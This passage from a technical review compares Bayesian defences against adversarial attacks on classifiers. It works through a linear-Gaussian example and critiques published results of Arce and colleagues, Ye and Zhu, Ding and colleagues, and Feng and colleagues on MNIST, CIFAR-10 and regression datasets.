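A more serious assumption is that future attacks will resemble the simulated ones. The Lamarr Institute's *Defense game* points out that such training makes a model robust to similar attacks, but that inputs generated in another way can still fool it. A distribution of attacks covers more possibilities than a single worst case, but it must include something close to what the attacker will do. The defence in operation depends on the same kind of guess, but the defender can revise that guess without retraining the classifier.

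Simulating an attack is easy only because gradient attacks are approximations. In 2023, Marro and Lombardi proved that attacking a classifier built from ReLUs, a common and simple component of neural networks, is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Training such a classifier to be robust, even on a single example, belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe are harder still, because the defender has to find weights for which no change works, while the attacker needs only one that does. If PGD misses a harmful change during training, the model isn't trained to resist it, and a different search may find it later.

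These proofs concern the hardest cases and don't establish how often PGD fails on ordinary pictures. Marro and Lombardi suggest, however, that the imbalance helps explain why attackers so often defeat robust classifiers. Their defence in operation, Counter-Attack, reverses the imbalance. Running it is NP-hard, while attacking it belongs to the harder class.

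## Do the two defences make the same predictions, and which protects better?

Gallego and colleagues describe training on simulated attacks as moving the computational load to the training phase. This also changes the calculation, because protection in training ties the label to the attacked copy instead of the clean input. The two defences can therefore give different predictions even if the defender computes both exactly.

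Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unifying Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, the 2026 revision of their paper, support this point with a linear-Gaussian counterexample. The input and the label are single numbers, and the only parameter is a slope $\theta$:

$$y = \theta x + \text{noise}, \qquad x' = x + \text{channel noise}$$

### One slope and one training pair

Suppose $\theta$ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and clean inputs follow the same distribution. The label noise has variance 0.25 and the channel noise has variance 1. The defender trains on the single pair $x = 1$, $y = 1$ and then receives $x' = 2$.

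In operation, she starts from the ordinary posterior for the slope, which has mean 0.8 and variance 0.2. She then infers the original input. Clean inputs cluster around 0 and the channel noise varies as much as they do, so the original behind $x' = 2$ has mean 1 and variance 0.5. Her prediction has mean 0.8 × 1 = 0.80. For the variance, she needs the average squares of the slope and the input, which are 0.84 and 1.5:

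$$0.84 \times 1.5 - 0.80^2 + 0.25 = 0.87$$

In training, she averages over the attacked copies of $x = 1$. The noise in these copies reaches the label multiplied by the slope, so the likelihood of the training label becomes

$$p(y = 1 \mid x = 1, \theta) = \mathcal{N}\big(1;\ \theta,\ 0.25 + \theta^2\big).$$

A steep slope can now fit the label because the attacked copy may have landed far from 1, and even a negative slope can fit if the copy landed below 0. Numerical integration gives the slope a posterior mean of 0.478 and a variance of 0.608, and the probability of a negative slope rises from about 4% to 18%. The model applies this slope directly to $x' = 2$, so the prediction has mean 0.96 and variance 4 × 0.608 + 0.25 = 2.68.

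Both defences give a lower prediction than the unprotected model's 1.60. Protection in operation lowers it by moving the input towards plausible originals, and protection in training lowers it by increasing the model's uncertainty about the slope.

The two variances depend on $x'$ in different ways:

$$V_{\text{operation}} = 0.05\,x'^2 + 0.67, \qquad V_{\text{training}} = 0.608\,x'^2 + 0.25$$

With these settings, the two defences' predictive variances are equal only when $x'$ is about 0.87 or −0.87. Other settings can't make them agree everywhere either, because they differ at $x' = 0$ whenever the channel is noisy and the slope might not be zero. At that point, the model protected in training multiplies its uncertain slope by zero, which leaves only the label noise. The defence in operation also allows for an original that was not 0, which adds variance.

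### What the training software computes instead

The experiments maximise the lower bound given by Jensen's inequality instead of fitting the exact posterior from this example. Arce and colleagues prove that the best solution to this easier problem is a Gibbs posterior, which is the prior multiplied by $\exp(-\text{average loss})$.

In the example, the Gibbs posterior for the slope is normal with mean 4/9 and variance 1/9, so it is narrower than the ordinary posterior. The predictions for $x' = 2$ are:

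| Method | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1.60 | 1.05 |
| Protection in operation | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Protection in training, exact posterior | 0.96 | 2.68 |
| Protection in training, lower bound | 0.89 | 0.69 |

The lower bound gives almost the same mean as the exact posterior but about a quarter of the variance. A defender who chose training because it makes the model cautious would lose much of that caution by using the lower bound.

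The two defences would disagree even with unlimited clean training pairs. If the true slope is 1, protection in operation then predicts a mean of 1.00 and a variance of 0.75, which is correct if the channel is right. The exact training posterior converges to a slope of 0.67 and predicts a mean of 1.34. The lower bound converges to a slope of 0.5 and predicts the correct mean. But both training versions give a variance of only 0.25 because they leave out the uncertainty about the original. A defender with the right attack model and enough computing power should therefore prefer protection in operation.

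### Accuracy on handwritten digits

She has to approximate when the inputs are images, and Arce and colleagues compared the approximations on MNIST, using a small Bayesian network with two convolutional layers. The attacks could change each digit by up to 2, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is enough to turn four pixels from black to white or to shift all 784 by about 0.07.

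The tests used four attacks: PGD with one step, PGD with 50 steps, an entropy attack and PGD+. The entropy attack made the network's prediction as uncertain as possible. PGD+, which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2024, used 25 steps to cause errors and 25 to raise uncertainty.

Three of the defences acted during training. The adversarial-training baseline learned from equal numbers of clean digits and digits under a fixed one-step attack. Another defence used the mixture channel. The third used the learned channel, in which a second network produces the attacks, and kept half of the training digits clean. The other two defences, the offline and online estimators, acted during operation.

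| Defence | Clean | One step | PGD | PGD+ | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Adversarial training | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Mixture channel | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Learned channel | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Online, in operation | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Offline, in operation | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

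The online defence was the most accurate under 50-step PGD, with 81% against 70% for the mixture channel. It was less accurate than the mixture channel on clean digits and under the other three attacks. If every attack is 50-step PGD, the mixture channel gets more digits right overall as long as fewer than about 42% of inputs are attacked. In most systems the share is probably much smaller, although it might not be for a filter that criminals target constantly.

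The share of clean pictures in training also strongly affected accuracy on clean pictures. When Arce and colleagues trained the learned-channel model only on attacked digits, its clean accuracy fell from 96% to 59%. For a model trained on randomised one-step attacks, the same change lowered clean accuracy from 96% to 84%.

### Confidence in the predictions

Accuracy measures only how often the most probable label is correct. Negative log-likelihood also takes confidence into account. It is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Lower is better, and a model that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10% scores 2.30.

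| Defence | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 16.33 |
| Adversarial training | 2.82 | 14.90 |
| Mixture channel | 0.22 | 2.88 |
| Learned channel | 0.38 | 4.64 |
| Online, in operation | 3.46 | 4.10 |
| Offline, in operation | 10.18 | 10.71 |

On clean digits, the online defence classified 89% correctly but scored worse than it would have by giving every digit equal probability, so it must have been very confident in some of its mistakes. If the loss on its correct answers was almost zero, the loss on the other 11% averaged about 31, which corresponds to a probability of around $2 \times 10^{-14}$ for the right digit. Under strong PGD, it made fewer mistakes than the mixture channel but still scored worse.

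Excessive smoothing, which Arce and colleagues blame for the lost clean accuracy, doesn't explain the log-likelihoods, because a prediction spread over many digits would score close to 2.30. The scores fit better with an estimator that puts nearly all its weight on one training picture and predicts that picture's label with near certainty. This can happen when a Gaussian channel has little noise.

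Overconfidence is especially harmful if the system passes uncertain cases to a person. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025), an earlier paper by the same three authors, reports that small changes to an input can make a Bayesian network's uncertainty estimates unreliable and make the network much worse at recognising unfamiliar inputs.

The later paper therefore tests selective accuracy. Half of the test pictures were digits and half were clothing from FashionMNIST, a collection in the same format. The score was the network's accuracy on the half of the pictures it was most certain about. The attacker tried to make the network misclassify the digits and become less certain about them, and to make it more certain about the clothing. The mixture and learned channels scored higher than both defences in operation at every attack strength, including the strong attacks where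 those defences had done better on plain accuracy.

### Regression with few inputs

Protection in operation should work better on low-dimensional data, because the training set is more likely to contain a close match for the original. Arce and colleagues tested this on two regression datasets, one of wine quality scores and one of buildings' energy needs. The table gives the root-mean-square error, which measures the typical size of an error in the units of the prediction.

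| Defence | Wine, clean | Wine, PGD+ | Energy, clean | Energy, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 22.47 | 2.32 | 9.73 |
| Adversarial training | 0.76 | 8.60 | 2.41 | 8.59 |
| Mixture channel | 0.74 | 1.53 | 2.27 | 4.69 |
| Learned channel | 0.79 | 0.96 | 2.25 | 5.91 |
| Online, in operation | 1.11 | 1.08 | 2.96 | 3.17 |
| Offline, in operation | 1.13 | 1.14 | 2.85 | 3.18 |

On the energy data, the defences in operation had the smallest errors under PGD+, the most damaging of the four attacks, but larger errors than the other models on clean inputs. Their confidence estimates were again poor. Under ordinary PGD, the negative log-likelihood was 7.23 for the online version and 36.11 for the offline one, compared with 3.33 for the mixture channel.

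On the wine data, the learned channel did better than both defences in operation, with and without an attack. The online defence's error stayed between 1.07 and 1.11 in all conditions. This does not show that the defence is robust, because a model that gave the same answer whatever its input would be just as stable.

Both approaches did less well on a third dataset, of house prices in California. Under ordinary PGD, the mixture channel had an error of 0.52, worse than the undefended model's 0.43. The online defence had an error of 0.44 both on clean data and under PGD, so it was about as inaccurate on clean data as the undefended model was under attack. The learned channel had an error of 0.41 under PGD, slightly better than with no defence, but its error on clean data was 0.33, compared with 0.20 for the undefended model.

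### A weak baseline for adversarial training

The 14% for adversarial training on MNIST is not a fair measure of the method. The adversarially trained baseline classified fewer clean digits correctly than the undefended network, and its accuracy was only 44% under a one-step attack, the kind used in its training. Arce and colleagues chose one-step training because their own channels also used one-step attacks.

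Their supplement adds a baseline trained with multi-step PGD. This model classified 95% of clean digits correctly, but its accuracy under PGD at a radius of 2 was still only 15%. They conclude that the stronger baseline doesn't change the comparison. However, its accuracy was 77% at a radius of about 1 and 41% at 1.5. One would expect such a steep fall from a model trained at a radius of about 1, because adversarial training offers no guarantee beyond the training radius.

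The mixture channel also used attacks of radius 1, but added random noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel moves an MNIST digit by about 2.8 in total, further than the test attacks could move it. The mixture channel may therefore have done better partly because its training pictures lay further from the originals. A deterministic baseline trained at a radius of 2 would help separate this effect from the benefit of modelling uncertainty about the attacker.

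On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the baseline worked better than it had before, and the gap was much smaller. With a shallow network, adversarial training reached 73% under PGD and the mixture channel reached 79%. The supplement also reports results for ResNet-18, a deeper network, but adversarial training did not exceed about 40% on that network, even on clean pictures.

The attacks on CIFAR-10 may also have been too weak. PGD should reduce accuracy at least as much as a single-step attack, but the adversarially trained shallow network had 71% accuracy after a single step and 73% after PGD. The undefended shallow network had 44% accuracy under PGD, compared with 6% on the simpler MNIST digits. The CIFAR-10 experiments did not include the defences used in operation, so MNIST provides the only direct comparison between the two approaches on images.

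### More simulated attacks per picture

The supplement also varies how many attacks the software simulates for each training picture. These are the results for the mixture channel on MNIST at a radius of 2, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Attacks per picture | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 (0.09) | 0.67 (0.27) |
| 5 | 0.98 (0.02) | 0.77 (0.15) |
| 10 | 0.98 (0.02) | 0.76 (0.19) |
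| 50 | 0.99 (0.01) | 0.83 (0.14) |

With 50 attacks per picture, the mixture channel did slightly better than the online defence under PGD and ten points better on clean digits. Protection in operation may therefore lose its advantage when the defender uses more computation in training.

The large standard deviations make this uncertain. The main comparison lists standard deviations of only 0.02 for the mixture channel and 0.03 for the online defence under PGD, but these measure variation over three test sets and may miss differences between training runs. The supplement provides an accidental check on the noise by comparing the lower bound with a tighter one. With a single attack per picture the two bounds are the same formula, yet their accuracies under PGD were 67% and 71%. With 50 attacks, the tighter bound reached 74%, so following the exact model more closely brought no clear gain.

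The extra training takes little time compared with the online defence. Simulating attacks raised the time per training batch on MNIST from 2.48 to 4.69 milliseconds. If the added time grows in proportion to the number of attacks, 50 attacks would bring it to about 113 milliseconds. The online defence takes 2,470 milliseconds to classify one digit, about as long as 22 such training batches.

### Whether the attacks targeted the defences in operation

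Arce and colleagues call their attacks white-box, meaning the attacker knows the model completely. They do not state, in the paper or its supplement, whether the attacks on the defences in operation followed the gradient of the whole defence or only of the network inside it. The online defence bases its answer largely on the similarity between $x'$ and stored pictures. An attack computed on the network alone would ignore this comparison, a problem that also affects tests of purification.

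Increasing PGD from one step to 50 lowered the network's accuracy from 32% to 6% without a defence, but only from 83% to 81% with the online defence. Either a robust defence or an attack aimed at the wrong target would produce this pattern.

Attacking the whole defence would be slow. Not counting the backward passes, fifty steps at 2.47 seconds each would take about two minutes per digit, or about 34 hours for a thousand digits attacked one after another. Until someone runs such a test, the 81% is best read as an upper limit on how well the online defence resists an attacker who knows about it.

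## What does the Bayesian treatment cost in computation and in assumptions?

Bayesian training extends adversarial training to account for uncertainty about the network's weights and about the attack. The software represents both uncertainties with random samples, and every sample needs its own passes through the network. The defender also has to make several assumptions that she can't derive from her training images.

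### Passes through the network

An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass per picture. Each step of a gradient attack takes another such pair, because the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Suppose the software draws $S$ settings of the weights, simulates $K$ attacks against each, and gives every attack $T$ steps. The number of pairs per picture is then

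$$\underbrace{S K T}_{\text{attacks}} + \underbrace{S K}_{\text{weight updates}} = S K (T+1).$$

| Training method | S | K | T | Pairs per picture in training | Forward passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial, one step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Adversarial, ten steps | 1 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| Bayesian, ten steps | 5 | 1 | 10 | 55 | 5 |

The Bayesian network in the last row needs 55 times as many pairs as an ordinary network. It needs only about 38 times as much computation, because an attack step can skip the gradient for the weights, which is about a third of the work in a pair. With enough processors, the five weight samples can run in parallel, but the ten attack steps have to run one after another.

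A defender who uses variational inference can avoid most of the factor $S$ in training. Maximising the lower bound used by Arce and colleagues requires only one draw of the weights per step, so training takes 11 pairs, the same as ordinary adversarial training, though the gradients are noisier. The defender can still draw five settings of the weights for each prediction. The Langevin scheme of Gallego and colleagues doesn't allow this saving, because it has to train every copy of the weights used for prediction.

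The measured times roughly agree with the count. On MNIST, one-step attacks should double the work per training batch, and the measured time rose by a factor of 1.9. The true factor may be higher, because Arce and colleagues had optimised their robust training code more than their standard code. On the three regression datasets, robust training ran slightly faster than standard training, which the method itself can't explain.

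### Memory and shortcuts for large networks

The CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, has about 11.2 million weights. The table shows the memory needed for different ways of describing uncertainty about these weights, at four bytes per number.

| What the software stores | Memory |
|---|---|
| One fixed setting | 45 megabytes |
| A mean and a spread per weight | 90 megabytes |
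| Five complete settings (an ensemble or Langevin samples) | 224 megabytes |
| A low-rank normal distribution with ten shared directions | 538 megabytes |
| A normal distribution with all correlations | 250 terabytes |
| All correlations, but only for the last layer | 97 megabytes |

Storage is therefore a minor burden unless the defender wants to keep every correlation between weights. Training needs further memory for the optimiser's records and for the intermediate results of each pass, which multiply if the weight samples run in parallel.

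Getting an accurate posterior is harder than finding the storage for it. Researchers treat Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampling method whose draws approach the true posterior, as the gold standard for Bayesian neural networks. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) put its practical limit at a few hundred thousand parameters, a figure that dates from work in 2021. ResNet-18 is dozens of times larger, so a defender has to use an approximation and can't check its quality against HMC.

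The last-layer shortcut saves the most computation. It fixes the weights of the earlier layers, which turn a picture into 512 features, and treats only the 5,130 weights and offsets of the final layer as uncertain. A prediction then needs one pass through the large part of the network, followed by five small multiplications. Robust training with ten-step attacks would take about 11 pairs of forward and backward passes instead of 55. But attacks work largely by changing the features, and the last-layer posterior treats the function that computes them as known. A low-rank posterior covers all the layers but still needs a full pass for every weight sample.

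### What the defender has to specify

| Modelling choice | Which defence needs it | Where it can come from |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's utilities and beliefs | Both, if she derives the channel from his decisions | Judgement, with help from records of past attacks |
| The changes he can make | Both | Judgement, which people can check by relabelling altered pictures |
| The attack channel | Both | Judgement for its form; training can adjust its settings |
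| The prior on the weights | Both | Mostly convention |
| The distribution of clean pictures | Operation only | The training pictures |

A defender who builds her channel from a gradient attack still makes the first row's assumptions about the attacker, because they are built into the attack. It assumes that he has access to the weights and wants to raise the loss as much as possible. An attacker who needs a stop sign to pass for a particular speed limit has a different aim and may choose a different change.

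Training can fill in part of the channel, but the second network in the learned channel learns what harms the current classifier, which may differ from what real attackers do. Clean training images contain no information about attackers, so collecting more of them won't correct a mistake in the channel.

Arce and colleagues give every weight a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, a common default that looks harmless by comparison. Their supplement shows that if the prior instead penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked pictures, the most probable weights are those of adversarial logit pairing, an earlier non-Bayesian defence. But such a prior depends on the training pictures and the attack, so it is really a training penalty.

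The earlier model with a single slope shows the effect of assuming the wrong channel. Suppose the defender has learned that the slope is 1 and receives $x' = 2$. Clean inputs have variance 1 and the label noise has variance 0.25. She averages exactly over the possible original inputs, but may be wrong about the variance of the channel noise.

| Variance she assumes | Actual variance | Her prediction | Squared error she expects | Actual average squared error |
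|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.82 | 0.34 | 1.42 |
| 1 | 0 (no attack) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

If she underestimates the attack, her actual error is about four times what she expects. If there is no attack, the defence raises her error from 0.25 to 1.25. The Bayesian calculation is correct in every row, so its stated uncertainty does not show her that her assumed channel is wrong.

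Small mismatches can be less serious in training. On MNIST, Arce and colleagues trained one network on equal numbers of clean digits and digits altered by a one-step attack with added Gaussian noise. The network classified 67% of digits correctly under 50 steps of PGD, 84% under PGD+ and 93% under the entropy attack, although it had trained on none of the three. All these attacks change pixels slightly, within the same distance limit, so the result doesn't extend to a sticker on a road sign or a rotated picture.

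### Two rules that fit no joint distribution

The channel isn't the only part of a Bayesian defence that can be wrong. Ye and Zhu's Bayesian Adversarial Learning alternates between two sampling rules, one for the learner's weights and one for the adversary's data:

$$p(\theta \mid \tilde{\mathcal{D}}) \propto e^{-L(\tilde{\mathcal{D}};\,\theta)}\, p(\theta), \qquad p(\tilde{\mathcal{D}} \mid \theta, \mathcal{D}) \propto e^{+L(\tilde{\mathcal{D}};\,\theta) - \alpha\, c(\tilde{\mathcal{D}},\, \mathcal{D})}$$

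Here $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}$ is the attacked version of the training data, $c$ is the cost of the changes and $\alpha$ sets how much the cost matters. This procedure, called Gibbs sampling, draws from a joint distribution if both rules are conditional distributions of that joint distribution.

Arce and colleagues prove that no such joint distribution exists. If one did, the learner's rule would require it to have the form $e^{-L}\, p(\theta)\, g(\tilde{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{D})$, where $g$ doesn't depend on $\theta$. For fixed weights, the adversary's distribution would then be proportional to $e^{-L} g$. To match the adversary's rule, $g$ would have to be proportional to $e^{2L - \alpha c}$, which does depend on $\theta$ because the loss does. The proof doesn't cover the case where the loss is the sum of a term that depends only on the weights and a term that depends only on the data. The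 rules would then be compatible, but the same attack would be the most harmful for every classifier.

For example, suppose there are two classifiers and two possible attacked datasets, A and B. The first classifier has loss 0 on A and 1 on B, the second has the reverse, and changes to the data carry no penalty. Given dataset A, the learner picks the first classifier 73% of the time. Given the first classifier, the adversary picks dataset A only 27% of the time. In the long run, the first classifier is paired with dataset A much more often after the learner's move than after the adversary's. The sampler can settle into a stable pattern, but its output depends on which side moved last.

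As a result, averaging predictions over these weights doesn't give a posterior predictive distribution, and the averages can't be interpreted using the usual theory. The proof doesn't show whether the resulting classifier resists attacks, and Arce and colleagues make no claim about this. Ordinary adversarial training doesn't sample from a posterior either, yet it can protect a network well. Experiments are needed to determine whether Ye and Zhu's method is useful.

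### Are Bayesian networks robust by themselves?

If a posterior over weights made a network robust, the defender would not need a channel. Several papers, mostly from 2017 to 2022, reported that Bayesian networks could detect attacked images or resist gradient attacks without special training. The idea was reasonable, since plausible settings of the weights should disagree about unusual inputs. There was also a theoretical argument that, with unlimited data, the gradients an attacker needs would vanish for realistic inputs.

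Feng and colleagues accept the theory but not the experimental claims. They found errors in the published code behind several of the positive results, and the evidence for robustness disappeared once they corrected them. They also trained their own networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with four methods of inference, including HMC. None of these networks withstood even fairly simple attacks. Detection also failed, even when the attacker tried only to change the predicted label and not to hide the attack.

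Randomness in the weights can make such tests misleading. A proper test must attack the prediction averaged over the weights, which takes $S$ pairs of forward and backward passes per attack step. A test that uses fewer passes can make a vulnerable network look robust, because uninformative gradients can cause the attack to fail.

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* extended this work in 2025 with attacks on the entire predictive distribution. The attacker either moves a single quantity, such as the predicted mean, towards a target or pulls the whole distribution towards one he has chosen. One set of experiments used Bayesian linear regression on three real datasets. The attacker aimed either to move the mean prediction to twice the average response or to produce a distribution with twice the mean and four times the variance. In the table, the limit on the total size of his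 changes is 0.5.

| Data | Distance from target mean, before | After | Divergence from target distribution, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 5.94 | 1.39 | 20.0 | 8.4 |
| Energy needs | 5.96 | 3.52 | 31.5 | 15.8 |
| House prices | 2.27 | 0.025 | 4.0 | 0.9 |

The posterior in these models can be computed from a formula, so poor approximation can't explain the failures. A small Bayesian neural network that predicts wine quality, fitted with a form of HMC, was also vulnerable. For one wine, the network's predicted probability of a quality score above 7.5 was almost zero, and an attack of size 0.7 raised it to more than 90%.

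The image experiment used a small digit classifier with a low-rank posterior. Such a network is normally less certain about pictures of letters than about digits, so a system can use its uncertainty to set unfamiliar inputs aside. Attacks of size 0.5 almost removed this difference. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attack of that size is equivalent to shifting every pixel by less than 0.02. The attacks made the network unsure about digits more easily than they made it confident about letters.

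Attacks on uncertainty don't always work. One attack failed to change the predictive variance of a regression with two unrelated inputs, trained on 70% of a dataset of 1,000 examples, because almost all of that variance was label noise, which the attacker couldn't influence. In a dataset of the same size whose two inputs had a correlation of about 0.98, the attack raised the variance. The data protected the first model, rather than the use of a posterior.

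The experiments also tested attackers with incomplete knowledge, which bears on what a defender should assume about them. In the wine example, the attacker wanted to raise a bottle's estimated value from 1.4 to 3. Not knowing the network's architecture made little difference. He missed the target by 0.73 when he had only a third of the training data, and by 1.36 when he had only the seven least informative of the eleven features. In a simpler regression, an attacker with different data and a different prior found no successful attack on the model's uncertainty. How much secrecy protects a system therefore depends on which details remain hidden.

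### A distribution over attacks, followed by particles

Ye and Zhu put distributions on both the weights and the attacks. Ding, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *How to beat a Bayesian adversary*, put one only on the attacks and look for a single best setting of the weights. This avoids the inconsistency, since the defender is solving an ordinary optimisation problem. Their adversary chooses a change $\delta$ from the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$ with probability density

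$$\pi_\gamma(\delta \mid x, y, \theta) \propto \exp\big(\gamma\, L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big),$$

and the defender minimises the average loss under this distribution. The number $\gamma$ sets how strongly the adversary prefers harmful changes. If three changes cause losses of 0.1, 1 and 3, the average loss is about 1.37 when $\gamma$ is close to 0, 2.64 when it is 1, and almost exactly 3 when it is 10. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, the problem turns into the min-max problem of adversarial training. The paper prints $\gamma = 0$ at this point, which must be a slip.

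The gradient of the average loss has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta F = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\gamma}\big[\nabla_\theta L\big] + \gamma\, \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\gamma}\big(L,\, \nabla_\theta L\big)$$

The covariance appears because the adversary changes his choices when the weights change. This term can make the objective improve when a classifier does worse on mild attacks, which never happens in the min-max problem. In the example with $\gamma = 1$, raising the middle loss from 1 to 1.1 lowers the average from 2.639 to 2.632, because the adversary then picks the worst change less often.

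The training method, Abram, follows the distribution with $N$ particles. Each particle is a candidate change to the picture and moves by noisy gradient steps that raise the loss without leaving the allowed region. Abram updates the weights at the same time, using the particles' average gradient and covariance. Because the weights change gradually, the particles can keep following the distribution without restarting after every update.

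Ding and colleagues prove that, in an idealised continuous-time version of the method, the particles and weights approach the behaviour of a system with infinitely many particles as $N$ grows. If the particles move in $d$ dimensions, with $d$ greater than four, the bound on the squared error shrinks in proportion to $N^{-2/d}$. Halving this bound for an MNIST digit would take about $10^{118}$ times as many particles, so it is not a practical guide to how many are needed. The average gradient may be accurate with far fewer particles.

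The second result is that the infinite system approaches the best weights exponentially fast. This requires the loss to be strongly convex, roughly bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and the allowed changes to be small enough. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that convexity is unrealistic for deep learning. They verify their conditions for a simple quadratic problem. Their proofs don't cover training on small random batches.

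With 128 particles and 10 steps, as in the MNIST experiment, each picture takes 128 × 11 = 1,408 pairs of passes, about 700 times as many as one-step adversarial training. A batch of 128 pictures would need 16,384 particles. Ding and colleagues therefore also tried a shortcut with one particle per picture, which takes 11 pairs, the same as ten-step adversarial training. The shortcut computes the covariance across different pictures, which is accurate only if the attacks on them are similar.

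The table shows accuracy in percent for both versions and for one-step adversarial training that starts from a random point. The Wasserstein attack limits how far brightness moves across the picture instead of how much each pixel changes. The Bayesian attack uses a sample from the adversary's distribution.

| Data and attack | Abram, 128 particles per picture | Abram, one particle per picture | One-step training |
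|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 92.4 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| MNIST, PGD | 78.2 | 95.9 | 98.9 |
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 8.8 | 5.1 | 62.6 |
| CIFAR-10, clean | – | 65.4 | 55.6 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | – | 11.2 | 43.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Wasserstein | – | 58.0 | 55.3 |
| CIFAR-10, Bayesian | – | 62.5 | 55.8 |

The lower-compute version did much better than the full one on MNIST, probably because each update used 128 images instead of one. Ding and colleagues conclude that Abram is weaker overall than the usual methods, though it did better under the Wasserstein and Bayesian attacks on CIFAR-10. That advantage comes from its higher accuracy on clean images. The Wasserstein attack lowered Abram's accuracy by about seven points and the one-step network's by less than one. The Bayesian attack on CIFAR-10 used $\gamma = 0.001$, which makes it almost pure random noise.

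The training used $\gamma = 1$, which may explain the poor results under PGD. With three possible changes, $\gamma = 1$ was enough to favour the worst one, but in a picture the harmless changes vastly outnumber the harmful ones. Suppose the loss is a sum of equal contributions from 784 pixels, each of which can move up or down within the same limit, and that the worst change raises the loss by 10. The adversary's average change then raises it by only 0.04 at $\gamma = 1$, and by 9.2 at $\gamma = 1000$. Real losses aren't additive, but training at $\gamma = 1$ probably exposes a network to something close to random noise, which offers little protection against deliberate attacks. A defender who trains against a distribution of attacks instead of the worst one has to make sure that harmful attacks still have a substantial share of the probability.

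### What the added uncertainty buys

The closest comparison with plain adversarial training is between two of Arce and colleagues' MNIST networks, the adversarial-training baseline and one trained on the same mix with Gaussian noise added to the attacked digits. The noise raised accuracy from 87% to 96% on clean digits, from 44% to 81% under a one-step attack, and from 14% to 67% under 50 steps of PGD. It lowered the negative log-likelihood under PGD from 14.90 to 3.56, so the network was much less confident in its mistakes.

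As with the mixture channel, a stronger baseline might narrow the gap. The comparison also lacks a network trained on noise alone, which would show how much the attack contributes. Still, adding noise to an attack takes no extra passes through the network (training uses two pairs per picture either way), so even a modest gain would be worth having.

The posterior over weights takes more computation and has less evidence behind it. Every network in the experiment was Bayesian, so the experiment can't show what the posterior adds. The undefended network had a posterior, and PGD still defeated it. A defender with limited computing power should therefore randomise the simulated attacks first. She should run five passes per prediction only if tests on her own pictures show that averaging over the weights improves accuracy or confidence under attack.

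## Can purification and smoothing make protection in operation affordable?

The defences in operation discussed so far search for the original among stored or simulated pictures. Purification and randomised smoothing avoid the search by replacing the origin distribution $p(x \mid x')$ with something a computer can produce directly. Purification keeps one restored picture $\hat{x}$, and smoothing uses a cloud of random noise around $x'$:

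$$\underbrace{\int p(y \mid x)\,p(x \mid x')\,dx}_{\text{exact average}} \qquad \underbrace{p(y \mid \hat{x})}_{\text{purification}} \qquad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\; p(y \mid x' + \delta)}_{\text{smoothing}}$$

Arce and colleagues describe most purifiers as non-Bayesian counterparts of their own defence in operation, because they put all the probability on a single restored image. Suppose that 60% of the plausible originals behind an input are 2s and 40% are 7s. Averaging exactly over these originals gives the label 2 a probability of 60%. A purifier returns one clean-looking digit, which the classifier labels with near certainty. The label may well be right, but a system that passes doubtful cases to a person can no longer identify this case as doubtful.

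### Smoothing as a special case of the average

The supplement to Arce and colleagues' paper derives smoothing from the full Bayesian prediction with three choices. The defender uses only the most probable setting of the weights, $\hat{\theta}$, instead of the whole posterior. She assumes that all pictures are equally likely before she receives $x'$, so $p(x)$ is constant. Her attack channel adds independent Gaussian noise to every pixel. Bayes' rule then gives

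$$p(x \mid x') \;\propto\; p(x' \mid x)\,p(x) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x' - x\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This expression stays the same if $x$ and $x'$ trade places, so it is also a Gaussian distribution for $x$, centred on $x'$. The possible originals are simply noisy copies of the observed picture, and the prediction becomes

$$p(y \mid x') = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\; p(y \mid x' + \delta,\, \hat{\theta}).$$

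A flat prior removes the sampling problem, because the defender needs no generative model or simulated attacker and never rejects a draw. But she also gives up everything she knew about clean pictures, since she now treats grey static as being as likely as a handwritten digit. In the earlier example with one number, she estimated an original of around 1 from an observed input of 2, but with a flat prior her estimate stays at 2. Smoothing averages the classifier's decisions around the input without moving the input towards anything more plausible.

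The derivation also differs slightly from the method in use, because it averages the classifier's probabilities, while randomised smoothing counts votes. If the only options are 2 and 7, and the classifier gives three noisy copies a 45%, 45% and 95% chance of being a 2, the average probability of a 2 is 62%, but 7 wins the vote two to one. The two rules agree when the classifier gives every copy a probability of 0 or 1.

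### The vote and its certificate

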